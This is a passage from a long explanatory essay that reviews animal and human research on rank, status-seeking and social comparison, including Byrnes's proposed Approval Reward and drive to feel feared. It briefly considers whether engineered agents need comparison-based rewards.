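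Fighting also has a winner effect. The Transmitter describes research by Dayu Lin's group at New York University on male aggression and the ventromedial hypothalamus. Longer winning streaks bring stronger and more general aggression, along with changes in how easily neurons fire and in the fine structure of their branches. Hu's tube-test winners became more persistent but not more aggressive, so winning seems to have at least two separable effects. The hypothalamus is part of Byrnes's Steering Subsystem, and Lin's results suggest that experience can adjust how strongly parts of that largely hardwired system respond.

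### How animals and people register rank

A mouse can detect an opponent's rank partly by smell. When Nelson and colleagues swabbed urine from a top-ranked male onto a bottom-ranked one, the bottom-ranked mouse did better in 66 percent of trials. The swab had no effect in groups of mice whose mediodorsal thalamus the researchers had destroyed, even though these mice could still recognize one another.

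When a top-ranked mouse was about to beat a third-ranked one, activity in its prefrontal and cingulate cortex began to change about seven seconds before they touched. In losers, activity changed only on contact. The winner may have recognized its opponent and expected to win, or it may have begun preparing to push.

Second-ranked mice are especially informative because they win some contests and lose others. When they beat a third-ranked mouse, 49 percent of the recorded cingulate neurons became less active and 29 percent became more active. When they lost to the top-ranked mouse, 27 percent became less active and 42 percent became more active. The animal's overall rank was the same in both cases, so these cells follow the current contest more closely than a fixed place in the group. Similarly, Rachum's Chicken-playing agents learned how to treat each opponent rather than where they stood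 overall.

People can learn a whole ranking, including the order of people they have never competed with. In *The Emergence and Representation of Knowledge about Social and Nonsocial Hierarchies* (Kumaran, Melo and Duzel, 2012), volunteers learned one social and one nonsocial hierarchy, then used what they had learned to make investment decisions. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and learning, tracked their growing knowledge of the social hierarchy but not of the nonsocial one. *Computations Underlying Social Hierarchy Learning* later found signals of other people's rank in the left amygdala and the front of the hippocampus, even when the task didn't require them.

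People can also learn to associate a face with a rank through direct competition. In an experiment in *Social brains and divides* (Ligneul, 2017), volunteers competed to judge which way most of a set of arrows pointed. Of three opponents, they beat one about a third of the time, another half the time and the last about two-thirds of the time. They later saw the opponents' faces in a brain scanner when nothing was at stake, and activity in areas of the prefrontal and temporal cortex reflected the ranks they had learned.

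These findings show that human brains track rank, sometimes even when people haven't been asked to. Tracking rank helps people decide whom to challenge or obey, so it is weak evidence that they want a higher rank. The review *Neural mechanisms of social dominance* notes that the exact pattern of brain activity also varies with the task and the images people see.

Brain structure varies with rank too. Noonan, Sallet and colleagues (2014), in *A Neural Circuit Covarying with Social Hierarchy in Macaques*, found that regions below the cortex differed between high-ranking and low-ranking monkeys. Years at the top or the bottom could have shaped these regions, or monkeys with certain brains could have been more likely to rise.

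### Do brains treat rank as a reward?

The most direct human evidence comes from a 2008 experiment by Caroline Zink and colleagues at the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). Seventy-two volunteers played a computer game for money in a brain scanner. The researchers gave each of them a rank that supposedly reflected skill, and occasionally showed them the picture and score of a better player and a worse one. NIH's *Brain Responds to Changes in Social Standing* (2008) reports that the better player had three stars and the worse player had one. Both players were simulated, and the researchers had fixed the results of every game in advance.

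The volunteers knew that the other players' scores couldn't affect their own winnings, and the researchers had told them to ignore those scores. Ranks stayed the same in the first part of the experiment, but in the second part a volunteer could move up or down after some games.

An area near the front of the brain that seems to be involved in assessing people was more active when participants saw the superior player than when they saw the inferior one. When the hierarchy was unstable, regions that process emotions and other people's intentions also became active. Outdoing the superior player engaged areas involved in planning actions. Doing worse than the inferior player engaged areas associated with emotional pain and frustration, and this response was stronger in people who had been happiest at the top.

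The result most relevant to a status motive is that the ventral striatum responded as much to the prospect of a change in rank as to winning money, according to NIMH's *Human Brain Appears "Hard-Wired" for Hierarchy*. The stars that showed rank brought no deference or extra money, so this is some evidence that people value rank even when it brings nothing else.

But NIMH also describes the ventral striatum as signaling how important an event is, and says it responded to a possible rise or fall in rank. A pure reward signal should go up for a promotion and down for a demotion, whereas a signal of importance could go up for both. The experiment therefore shows that people's brains treat rank as important, but it is weaker evidence that they treat it as rewarding.

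A Japanese study from the same year has a similar problem. Nineteen volunteers gambled for money and, in a separate task, read what supposed evaluators thought of their character. Scientific American's *For the Brain, Cash Is Good, Status Is Better* reports that the striatum responded to both high and low appraisals but not to neutral ones, and to both winning and losing money. Norihiro Sadato, one of the researchers, concluded that the brain values reputation and money on the same scale. The overlap is consistent with that, but different neurons within the striatum could also be responding to reputation and to money.

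Scans of adults can't establish that the response to hierarchy is "hard-wired", the term used by Zink and in NIMH's headline. The volunteers had spent decades in schools and workplaces where high scores bring praise, jobs and money, so a learned goal could produce the same activity as an innate drive. *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum* (2007) found that the striatum also responds to how one's pay compares with someone else's.

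To study the link between rank and reward, De Paula Cunha Almeida and colleagues trained 28 male mice to expect a sweet drink after a tone. On the final day, ten mice competed for the drink, eight received it beside a cagemate on the other side of a mesh, and ten received it alone. The researchers then counted recently active neurons in eight brain regions. High- and low-ranked mice differed most clearly among those that got the drink alone. Mice that had won more drinks in earlier contests seemed to have more activity in the anterior cingulate, amygdala and hippocampus.

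This is only a lead for further research. None of those three correlations remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. A correlation between urine-mark rank and activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, did remain significant, but the paper describes its direction inconsistently. If the pattern is real, rank might change how a mouse responds to rewards, or mice that respond more strongly to rewards might be more likely to rise in rank. The reward was a drink, so these results don't show whether rank itself is rewarding.

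*Latency to Reward Predicts Social Dominance in Rats* reports that stimulating dopamine neurons made rats reach contested rewards sooner and win more of them, though the comparison included very few animals. The same objection applies here, since the rats may simply have wanted the reward more.

There is better evidence that losing rank is unpleasant. *Astrocyte-derived dominance winning reverses chronic stress-induced depressive behaviors* reports that defeats can produce a depression-like state in previously dominant mice, and that winning could reverse depressive behavior. The study produced the wins through astrocytes, which are support cells in the brain, so the treatment might have affected mood directly. A cleaner test would let a mouse press a lever for a chance to beat a weaker cagemate with no food, mate or territory at stake. If the mouse kept pressing, that would suggest it found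 winning rewarding, though it might instead like the fight itself. The test would also not show whether any reward from winning resembles the innate drive to feel feared that Byrnes has proposed.

### Testosterone and serotonin

The strongest test of testosterone's short-term effects in people found no evidence that it makes them more competitive, although popular accounts often treat it as the hormone of competition. In *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) randomly gave 1,000 men either a placebo or a dose of testosterone gel in the nose that earlier work had shown to raise blood testosterone by 60 to 80 percent. Half an hour later, the men chose whether to be paid a fixed rate for a task or compete in a tournament.

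The share of men choosing the tournament was 1.9 percentage points higher with testosterone (95 percent confidence interval −4.1 to 7.9), so a large effect is unlikely. The trial also found no effect on its other eight main outcomes, which covered generosity, trust, punishing unfair offers and taking risks. For example, if testosterone increases status-seeking and costly generosity brings more status, men given testosterone should be less put off by a higher price of giving to charity, but they weren't.

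Earlier experiments on these economic choices had produced mixed results, and those that reported significant effects had between 24 and 118 participants. Small studies are more likely to produce false positives, so the large trial deserves more weight. It does not rule out slower effects, including any that begin in the womb or at puberty, and it provides no evidence about women. Choosing a tournament in private is a fairly weak measure of wanting status, since nobody else sees who wins.

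The evidence from mice doesn't settle whether testosterone drives contests for rank. Zhou and colleagues could raise a mouse's rank without changing its testosterone. But Nelson and colleagues found higher sperm counts and heavier salivary glands in top-ranked males than in bottom-ranked ones, and both traits depend on testosterone and related hormones. They measured these traits alongside rank, so the differences could be a result of dominance. Testosterone may help an animal prepare for or respond to competition over weeks without directly triggering the desire to win.

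The evidence on serotonin covers more species but is harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues cite experiments in which crayfish and lobsters injected with serotonin retreated less and fought for longer. In monkeys, raising serotonin activity made it easier to become dominant, and lowering it had the opposite effect. They also cite an influence of serotonin on social dominance in people. The crustacean results concern persistence, but a monkey could rise in rank because it persists longer, is calmer, or gets on better with its allies.

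Fan's own experiment strengthens the case that the dorsal raphe is involved, since stimulating the pathway's endings there raised rank. But the pathway reaches inhibitory neurons in the raphe as well as those that release serotonin, so the result doesn't show that serotonin affects rank. The stimulation also reduced anxiety, and a less anxious mouse might resist backing down for reasons unrelated to wanting higher rank.

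### What mice can't show about prestige

The tube test measures dominance rather than prestige, because the losing mouse yields to pressure from its opponent. No mouse in these experiments had a skill that others wanted to copy, and the losers had no way to show admiration. The circuits that keep a mouse pushing could still contribute to human ambition, for example by keeping a violinist practicing after a failed audition, but the experiments don't test this.

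Results from mice may not transfer directly to people. The review *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* notes considerable differences in social behavior, which raise the possibility that the brain mechanisms also differ. The main circuit experiments used only male mice, and De Paula Cunha Almeida and colleagues say researchers still don't know which tests reliably measure dominance in females.

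Judging human status often requires working out what other people want. Mason, Magee and Fiske (2014), in *Neural substrates of social status inference*, found that such judgments involved brain areas people use to infer what others are thinking. They argue that observers look for whose goals direct an interaction and who puts their own wishes aside. To tell prestige from dominance, an observer would also need to know why someone defers, since an apprentice who admires a teacher and a hostage who fears a captor may both do as they are told.

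The Japanese study comes closest to measuring prestige because it recorded responses to other people's good opinion. But those opinions were strangers' comments on a personality questionnaire, which are very different from a reputation earned through skill. Zink's volunteers held a rank that supposedly came from skill, but nobody deferred to them or asked for their advice. An experiment on prestige would have to let people choose whom to learn from, then measure how the chosen expert's brain responds when being chosen brings no money or power.

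## Does the brain judge a reward by what others receive?

In Caroline Zink's experiment, people's brains responded to stars that marked other players as better or worse. Comparison can also matter when nobody has a rank. For example, a worker may be disappointed with her raise after she hears that a colleague got a larger one.

People who react this way might want to be ahead of others, which is close to a status motive. Or they might only dislike being behind, and be happy if everyone earned the same.

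### An experiment with paired scanners

Klaus Fliessbach and colleagues at the University of Bonn ran the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum*. According to Medical Xpress' *Money motivates* (2007), 38 men took part in pairs, each pair lying in two scanners at the same time. In every round, both men judged how many dots were on a screen, then learned whether each had answered correctly and how much each had earned.

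*Neural responses to advantageous and disadvantageous inequity* (Fliessbach, Phillipps and colleagues, 2012) describes the procedure in more detail. The dots appeared for 1.5 seconds, followed by a number 20 percent above or below the true count. Each man pressed a button to say whether there had been more or fewer dots than that number. If both men were wrong, neither earned anything. If only one was right, he earned about 30 or 60 euros and his partner got nothing. If both were right, a computer chose at random from six pairs of payments, so a man could earn half as much as his partner, the same amount or twice as much. After 300 rounds, the researchers picked one at random and paid each man what he had earned in it.

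This design rules out several explanations. When both men answered correctly, the better-paid man hadn't earned his extra money by performing better, and nobody had chosen to treat his partner unfairly. In some rounds a man earned 60 euros while his partner earned 30, 60 or 120. If his brain responded only to his own pay, its response should have been the same in all three cases.

But activity in the ventral striatum rose with the ratio of a man's pay to his partner's. This reward-related area also responded to possible changes of rank in Zink's study. When one man earned 120 euros and the other 60, activity rose strongly in the first man and fell in the second, although the second had also answered correctly and earned money. The response was strongest when a man was right and his partner wrong, though that could partly reflect pleasure at doing better on the task.

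The effect of the payment's absolute size is less clear. Medical Xpress reports that 60 euros produced a stronger response than 30. But *Employment Opportunity as a Professional fMRI Subject*, a blog post by Neurocritic (2007), quotes the paper's finding of no significant difference between high and low payments in the ventral striatum. With so few participants, that result doesn't show that the striatum doesn't respond to absolute amounts.

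The experiment shows that a partner's pay changed the brain's response, but not that anyone would give up money to earn more than their partner. The men never had to choose between earning more and earning more than someone else, and economic theory mainly concerns what people choose. Armin Falk, one of the economists on the team, therefore seems to have overstated the result when he said that it clearly contradicted traditional economic theory, in which only the absolute size of a reward matters.

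### Disliking being behind and enjoying being ahead

A response that rises with relative pay could come from disappointment at being behind, pleasure at being ahead or both. To separate them, Fliessbach and colleagues added 32 women to data from 32 of the men for the 2012 paper. They compared rounds in which a participant earned about 60 euros, and three to six months later they asked participants how pleasant each outcome was:

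| Partner's pay | Ventral striatum, compared with equal pay | Average rating, from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 euros | Lower | 1.3 |
| 60 euros | – | 4.0 |
| 30 euros | Slightly higher, but not significantly | 3.5 |

Nobody preferred being behind to being equal. Sixteen people preferred being equal to being ahead, nine preferred being ahead, and the rest didn't mind. This is fairly good evidence that people dislike being behind, but weak evidence that they enjoy being ahead. Men and women didn't differ significantly in their ratings or brain responses.

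A formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt helps to make the difference precise. *The role of the striatum in social behavior* describes their idea, that people find unequal payoffs unpleasant and try to reduce them, as influential. For two people, the formula is:

utility = own payoff − a × (amount behind) − b × (amount ahead)

Utility here means how much someone values an outcome. The amount behind is zero for anyone who is equal or ahead, and the amount ahead is zero for anyone who is equal or behind. These are the utilities of three people who each earn 60 euros:

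| Partner's pay | Cares only about own pay (a = 0, b = 0) | Dislikes inequality (a = 0.5, b = 0.25) | Enjoys superiority (a = 0.5, b = −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 euros | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 euros | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 euros | 60 | 52.5 | 67.5 |

The last two people dislike being behind to the same degree and differ only in the sign of b. Being 30 euros ahead lowers utility by 7.5 points when b is positive and raises it by 7.5 points when b is negative, because subtracting a negative number adds. Only a negative b resembles a status motive, since the person then likes being ahead and may even pay to reduce someone else's earnings.

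The average ratings in Bonn fit a small positive b, whereas the scans fit a b near zero or slightly negative. Fliessbach and colleagues suggest that people may feel they should dislike being ahead, and so understate their pleasure when asked. That is plausible, but the scans are poor evidence of hidden pleasure, because the extra activity when people were ahead was not statistically significant.

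Other experiments found stronger signs of pleasure. *Medial prefrontal cortex and striatum mediate the influence of social comparison* reports that, in a lottery, the striatum was more active when people won more than someone else than when they won alone. *The envious brain* (2010) found that even when people lost money, learning that someone else had lost more could raise striatal activity to about the level of a real gain.

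But some evidence points the other way. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2010) made one person in each pair better off before scanning began. According to Fliessbach and colleagues, being ahead then went with lower striatal activity, even though people rated it more favorably. They suggest that people whose higher position was already secure were free to think about fairness. In *Neural Correlates of Advantageous and Disadvantageous Inequity in Sharing Decisions*, Güroğlu, Will and Crone (2014) let people choose how to divide money. The ventral striatum was active when they chose a split that gave the other person more, which wouldn't be expected if being ahead were simply rewarding. The sign of b probably varies between people, and it may depend on how secure they feel and whether they chose the outcome.

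Comparison with several people is harder to study. In *The Neural Circuitry of Reward Processing in Complex Social Comparison*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2013) scanned 19 men who each believed they were playing with two others. The striatum was less active when a man earned the least of the three than when he earned the middle or highest amount, and its activity didn't differ significantly between those two positions. People may mainly want to avoid coming last, but the lowest earners also received less money, for example 20 yuan rather than 40 or 60, so the lower activity could instead reflect ordinary disappointment with the amount.

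The size of the gap matters too. *P2 Manifests Subjective Evaluation of Reward Processing Under Social Comparison* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that students who earned 10 yuan were more satisfied when their partner earned 20 than when their partner earned 40. The Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts this, because its penalty for earning less than someone else grows with the difference.

### Does the pattern hold for status as well as money?

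An upward comparison is with someone better off, and a downward comparison is with someone worse off. A meta-analysis by Luo and colleagues (2018) linked downward comparison to the ventral striatum on both sides of the brain, and upward comparison to the insula and anterior cingulate, areas that often respond to losses. That analysis mixed money and status, so Yaple and Yu analyzed them separately in *Upward and downward comparisons across monetary and status domains* (2020). Their meta-analysis covered 39 scanning studies on money, with 1,231 participants, and 23 on status, with 572 participants.

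The pattern for money was similar to Luo's. For status, downward comparison activated only one cluster, about the size of a pea, in the right striatum. The corresponding cluster for money was more than 30 times as large. The status cluster also disappeared in about one in six of the checks that left out one study at a time. Upward comparisons of status activated part of the cingulate, as those of money did, but not the insula.

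Yaple and Yu conclude that this partially supports the idea that the brain values money and status on a common scale. The evidence on status is thin. The money results look more solid, but 22 of the 39 studies used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A low offer puts the second player behind the first, but it also means less money and an insult from another person. Brain activity labeled "upward comparison" in this game could therefore be a response to any of the three.

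The status studies vary even more. Nine gave people a rank based on a task, but others asked them to judge profiles, faces, postures or personality traits. Looking at a submissive face differs from outranking someone. The paper's methods section also swaps the definitions of upward and downward comparison, which is probably a writing error, since the results and discussion use the terms in the usual way.

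### Overfishing a shared lake

If comparison affects choices as well as brain activity, it could make people compete when they would do better to hold back. *Mine or ours?* (Martinez-Saito, Andraszewicz and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a fishing game. In each round, a participant took one, two or three fish from a lake and earned 0.25 Swiss francs for each. The remaining stock then grew by half, up to a maximum of 16 fish. Participants were told that the stock would hold steady if the lake lost six fish per round, so three people could safely take two each. A session ended after eight rounds, or earlier if the lake ran out of fish.

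The researchers told 24 participants that two other people were fishing in the same lake, and told another 26 that some of the fish migrated to neighboring lakes. The same number of fish disappeared in both conditions, based on recordings of earlier players, so the conditions differed only in what participants believed was taking the fish.

Sessions lasted 6.28 rounds on average when participants fished against human rivals and 6.93 rounds when fish migrated instead. Participants tended to take more fish in the next round after the two rivals had taken three each, but fewer after six fish had migrated. Because the researchers assigned people to the conditions at random, this is good evidence that the presence of rivals caused heavier fishing.

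To explain the difference, Martinez-Saito and colleagues fitted a reinforcement learning model with this reward:

reward = (1 − w) × own catch + w × (own catch − others' average catch)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much a person cares about how their catch compares with others'. Someone with w = 0.5 who catches two fish gets a reward of 0.5 if the others catch three each, but 1.5 if they catch one each. Being ahead is therefore rewarding, as it is with a negative b in the Fehr-Schmidt formula. After each round, the model moves its value for each net size toward the reward that size brought or would have brought.

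In the group with human rivals, this model ranked above one based only on a person's own catch, one that rewarded sustainable fishing, and a version of the Fehr-Schmidt model. The evidence that people overfished because they enjoyed being ahead is weaker than this ranking suggests. The Fehr-Schmidt model predicted choices almost as well and ranked lower partly because it had two more adjustable numbers per person. When the researchers simulated players who followed the comparison model, their method identified that model in only 38 percent of runs.

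The fitted weights are also hard to interpret, because in the published equations w has no effect on which net a participant should prefer. The formula simplifies to the participant's own catch minus w times the others' average catch. In any given round, the others catch the same amount whichever net the participant chooses, so comparison lowers the value of all three nets equally. But the paper reports that participants with a higher fitted w increased their catch more after rivals had overfished. The fitting may have depended on a detail that the equations leave out.

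Comparison could still lead people who plan ahead to overfish. A fish left in the lake helps rivals as much as oneself, so leaving it there does nothing for someone who cares only about being ahead. But people may also fish harder against rivals to retaliate, or because they expect others to take whatever they leave. According to the paper, a perfectly selfish player would always use the largest net against human rivals, even without caring how much those rivals earned.

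The brain scans don't show which explanation is right. In the group with rivals, activity in the ventral striatum tracked the model's prediction errors, the gaps between expected and actual reward (p = 0.04). There was no clear sign of this in the migration group, but the difference between the groups was not quite significant (p = 0.06). In both groups, losing six fish reduced striatal activity more than a smaller loss did, and there was no clear evidence that the reduction was greater when people had taken the fish. The striatum may therefore have been responding mainly to the shrinking stock.

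### What else could a striatal response mean?

Yaple and Yu warn about reverse inference, which means inferring a mental state from brain activity. Suppose, for illustration, that we think there is a 30 percent chance that a task makes people enjoy being superior. Suppose also that the striatum responds in 80 percent of tasks that do this and 60 percent of tasks that don't. Seeing a response should then raise our estimate only to about 36 percent. The striatum responds to so many things that its activity alone is weak evidence of any particular motive.

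In the Bonn experiment, activity fell when a partner earned an unusually large amount, whereas a signal of surprise alone should have risen. A signal that an outcome was worse than expected fits better. People who expect equal pay for equal work would be disappointed to get half as much as their partner, even if they didn't care about rank.

A partner's 120 euros might also matter because it shows what else the computer could have paid. Fliessbach and colleagues note that striatal responses depend on the available alternatives and on past rewards, even without other people. The lottery experiment helps control for this because people who played alone also saw what the other lottery would have paid. The striatum still responded more when they beat another person, which suggests that at least part of the effect is social.

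Concern for fairness can't explain the Bonn results by itself. If the striatum responded only to unfairness, its activity should have fallen when people were ahead as well as when they were behind. Concern for fairness combined with a desire for higher position could explain them, since both would lower activity when people were behind. When people were ahead, the unfairness would lower activity but their better position would raise it, so the two effects might roughly cancel out.

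The striatum also helps people learn from outcomes. In *Social comparison modulates the neural responses to regret and subsequent risk-taking behavior*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2018) had 30 people open boxes one at a time, up to a maximum of eight. Seven boxes held gold, and one held a devil that took away all the gold from that round. Participants then saw how another player had done with the same boxes. When they had done worse than the other player, they felt more regret, showed less activity in the right ventral striatum and took more risks in the next round. The signal might therefore have prompted them to try something different rather than measured their status.

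But in this game, such a prompt wasn't much use. Participants who stopped in time saw where the devil had been anyway, and its position changed at random in every round, so they couldn't use the other player's score to predict the next set of boxes. They may have been applying a habit of learning from others that works well elsewhere, or they may have disliked losing to someone.

A scanner also averages the activity of many neurons, which may respond differently. *A neuronal reward inequity signal in primate striatum* describes recordings from 152 neurons in monkeys. The activity of 34 of them reflected both the monkey's own reward and inequality between its reward and another monkey's. Most of these responses occurred only when the monkey got less than the other or only when it got more. One neuron became less active as the monkey's own reward grew but more active when the monkey got less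 than the other. Disliking getting less and liking getting more than another could therefore depend on different cells in the same area.

A brain response is stronger evidence of a motive when it is linked to behavior outside the scanner. Meshi, Morawetz and Heekeren (2013), in *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self*, showed 31 people flattering words that strangers had supposedly chosen to describe them or someone else. People whose left nucleus accumbens, in the ventral striatum, responded more to praise for themselves than to praise for the other person also used Facebook more intensely. The response to winning money didn't predict Facebook use, which suggests that the accumbens measure reflected something specific to reputation. But people use Facebook for many reasons, and heavy use might make them more sensitive to praise.

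### Why would evolution build in comparison?

The reproductive benefits of high rank offer one explanation. Two economic models show how comparison could have evolved even without contests for rank.

In a 2004 model, Larry Samuelson proposed that other people's success is evidence of what is achievable. Suppose a forager thinks good and bad years are equally likely, and her neighbor fills a basket in 80 percent of good years and 20 percent of bad ones. If the neighbor comes home with a full basket, the chance that this is a good year rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the forager should probably search harder.

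A perfect reasoner could draw this conclusion without envy. Samuelson argues that evolution can't equip an animal to reason correctly about every situation, so it may build in dissatisfaction at having less than others as a rough substitute. This better explains why people dislike having less than why they might enjoy having more. It also suggests that people should compare themselves mainly with those in similar circumstances, whose results are better evidence of their own prospects.

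In 2007, Luis Rayo and Gary Becker assumed that feelings of reward have a limited range and can't register very small differences. If a reward scale has ten steps covering meals from 0 to 1,000 calories, each step covers 100 calories, so meals of 420 and 460 calories feel the same. If the same ten steps cover only 400 to 500 calories, each step covers 10 calories and the larger meal clearly feels better. The scale works best when it centers on what the individual can realistically expect.

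Other people's results and one's own past results are both good guides to what to expect, so the model explains why people get used to good fortune as well as why they compare themselves with peers. On this account, beating one's peers feels good because it means doing better than expected. Wanting them to do badly would be a side effect, since a person can beat the average either by improving or by making others do worse.

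### Would an engineered agent need comparison?

Samuelson's argument applies less strongly to artificial agents. An agent could learn from experience that seeing others do better is a good reason to explore. Programmers can also let agents share what they have found, which removes much of the need to guess from others' success. If learning or sharing worked badly, programmers might add a penalty for falling behind as a shortcut, but a reward for trying new things might work just as well.

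Rayo and Becker's limit on fine distinctions is less of a problem for computers. A standard 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, enough to distinguish 420 from 460 on a scale that runs into the thousands. But learning can become unstable when rewards vary greatly in size, so engineers often rescale them. DeepMind's Atari-playing system, for example, counted every increase in score as 1 and every decrease as −1.

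Some training methods use peer comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training language models, compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question, which helps identify the answers that were better than usual. It doesn't reward a model for making other answers worse, because one answer can't affect the others' scores. But an agent that worked alongside its rivals might gain by holding them back if its programmers subtracted the rivals' scores from its own.

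The problem of limited range could return if brain-inspired hardware represented rewards with only a few distinguishable levels. Even then, an agent could adjust its scale to its own past results. Neither economic model gives engineers a strong reason to make an agent care about being ahead of others.

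## Is the desire for status innate or built from simpler social rewards?

Evolution could make sugar rewarding because receptors on the tongue detect it, but no receptor detects status. A person's rank depends on what other people think, and its outward signs vary widely between societies, from a herd of cattle to a professorship. People spend decades pursuing professorships, even though genes that spread among hunter-gatherers can't contain a description of one.

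In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with an example. Maya may be delighted if Jun tells her that Xiu thinks she is cute. If Jun names Fang instead, Maya might feel nothing or feel uncomfortable, even though the two sentences sound almost the same. The difference comes from what she has learned about Xiu and Fang.

The cortex learns concepts like "Xiu" from scratch, so Maya's genes can't specify which neurons will represent Xiu. They therefore can't contain an instruction to connect "Xiu admires me" to pleasure. Byrnes calls the problem of how learned concepts get linked to innate reactions the symbol grounding problem.

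Maya could have learned to value admiration because it brought her help and invitations. But a desire learned this way should fade when admiration stops predicting reward. Byrnes thinks innate drives must also be involved, and he looks for one that genes could plausibly build.

Fear of spiders shows how genes might produce a desire for admiration. The brainstem contains a crude detector that sets off alarm in response to small, skittering shapes. A learning circuit that Byrnes calls a short-term predictor learns which patterns in the cortex accompany the alarm, and later triggers the alarm itself when those patterns return. Eventually the word "spider" is enough to trigger it. The genes supply only the crude detector and the learning rule. A desire for admiration could develop similarly if being admired regularly coincides with some simple event that the brainstem can detect.

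### From a face to a reward

Byrnes's proposal starts with detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. They switch on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking of a person". Predictors then extend the signal to people who are absent.

The next step is to register what the other person feels. When the signal comes on, Maya's brain briefly stops attending to her own body, and her concepts of feelings settle on whatever fits the person in front of her, such as "pleased" if Xiu is smiling. Another predictor has already learned from Maya's own feelings which of these concepts go with pleasure, so it gives the same output for Xiu's pleasure. The predictor has to stop learning during this fraction of a second. Otherwise, because Xiu's smiles don't match the state of Maya's own body, it would gradually learn not to respond to them.

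From this, Maya's brain can work out how Xiu feels, but not how he feels about her. Byrnes thinks no extra machinery is needed for that. The detectors respond most strongly when someone turns to face Maya, meets her eyes or says "hey" to her, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. A colleague may look straight at her while angry about traffic, but the link only has to hold often enough for her brain to learn it.

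Two settings then determine the reward. One marks the other person as a friend or an enemy and reverses the sign for enemies. The other is physiological arousal, a momentary jump in alertness that reflects how much seems to be at stake. A simplified version of the proposal is:

reward = friend setting × arousal × other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose the friend setting is 1 for friends and −1 for enemies, and a pleased look counts as 0.5. A smile from Maya's boss, with arousal at 0.8, gives a reward of 0.4. The same smile from a friendly neighbor, with arousal at 0.2, gives only 0.1. A scowl counts as −0.5, so an enemy's scowl at an arousal of 0.8 also gives a reward of 0.4, because the two negatives multiply to a positive.

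Byrnes used to think that people want admiration mainly from those they admire, but he now thinks they want it from anyone whose reactions feel important. He mentions his nine-year-old, who craves his parents' admiration but barely cared that a four-year-old idolized him.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four rewards:

| | The other person is thinking about me | The other person isn't thinking about me |
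|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Approval Reward: wanting them to like and admire me | Sympathy Reward: wanting them to be happy |
| **Enemy** | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights with them | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting them to suffer |

These names refer to groups of situations in which a single circuit fires. The two rewards in the bottom row would produce spite. Approval Reward would produce a status motive, because it makes admiration rewarding even when admiration brings nothing else.

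The friend setting may be too simple. A reader of *Social drives 1* cited a finding by Abraham Tesser and colleagues that being outperformed at something important to us is more threatening when the other person is close to us. The reader asked whether the setting tracks how someone is likely to affect our own status. If it does, the circuit would need to measure status before it could produce a desire for status, and Byrnes's explanation would be circular.

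### Credit, prestige, norms and pride

Approval Reward most directly leads people to seek credit and avoid blame. When Maya fixes a friend's bicycle, the friend is pleased and thinking of her, so the circuit fires. Byrnes says this can lead to a real desire to help, but also to flattery, hidden mistakes and arguments over who did the work.

Prestige-seeking comes from the same reward. Sometimes people are pleased to see Maya because they like and admire her in general, not because of anything she has just done. If she finds those meetings rewarding, she will want to become the kind of person others are pleased to see.

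People also adopt the norms of those whose approval matters to them. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds rather than forty-year-olds. Punishing people who break norms is harder to explain, because it wins approval only if others already see it as a sign of good values. Byrnes suggests that punishment began with ordinary conflicts of interest, such as two sisters fighting over whether to order pizza or sushi. Once people had learned that anger reveals what someone cares about, they could show their values by getting angry at people who broke norms.

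In Byrnes's account, pride also depends on the ability of the circuit's predictors to trigger real rewards and penalties from thoughts alone. He reasons that if the brain penalized people only for seeing a spider, they would learn to close their eyes instead of leaving the room. If he is right, imagining a friend's admiration would give a weak version of the reward for receiving it. He noticed that when someone important praises one of his essays, he feels an urge to reread it, and he suspects that he is picturing that person enjoying each paragraph. He guesses that some people imagine reactions like this 10,000 times a day.

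On this view the reward is innate, while the desire for a professorship or a seat at the popular table is learned.

### A separate drive to feel feared

Approval Reward can't easily explain playground bullying, because that reward depends on other people's pleasure, and a child forced to hand over his lunch money isn't pleased. Schadenfreude or Provocation Reward could make an enemy's fear enjoyable, but people who seek dominance often want submission from those they have nothing against.

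Byrnes therefore proposes a second circuit, which produces a "drive to feel feared". It would work much like the first, but respond to signs of someone else's fear or submission rather than their pleasure. This drive would have evolved because an animal whose rivals submit gets first access to food and mates without fighting. In Byrnes's first version, the circuit might also fire when Maya sees a friend submit to a bully who is threatening them both, so he suggests it could switch off whenever she is afraid herself.

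Questionnaire studies support a distinction between wanting dominance and wanting prestige. *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives* (Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues, 2019) separates a desire for coercive power from desires for prestige and for leadership. According to LMU Munich, earlier researchers combined these desires into a single "power motive", which probably explains why their results varied with the questionnaire. Stavrova (2023) found in *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it* that more cynical people scored higher on the dominance motive but not on the prestige or leadership motives. This is good evidence that people can want dominance without wanting more prestige than others do. It doesn't show that the two desires come from separate brain circuits, since a person can like chess and dislike football without having a circuit for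 each.

### A circuit nobody has found

The key neuron groups in Byrnes's account are hypothetical. Nobody has identified cells that mark people as friends or enemies, or cells that respond to another person's pleasure in the way he describes. He guesses they are among the hundreds of small, unstudied groups in the hypothalamus. He is very confident about the crude detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings, and much less sure about his account of the specific social drives, which he calls oversimplified at best.

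His main argument is an analogy. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* describes a small group of hypothalamic neurons that produces hunger, makes food more rewarding and reduces sensitivity to pain. Rodents also have groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that control innate social reactions. A small circuit could therefore plausibly make admiration rewarding, but the analogy doesn't show that such a circuit exists.

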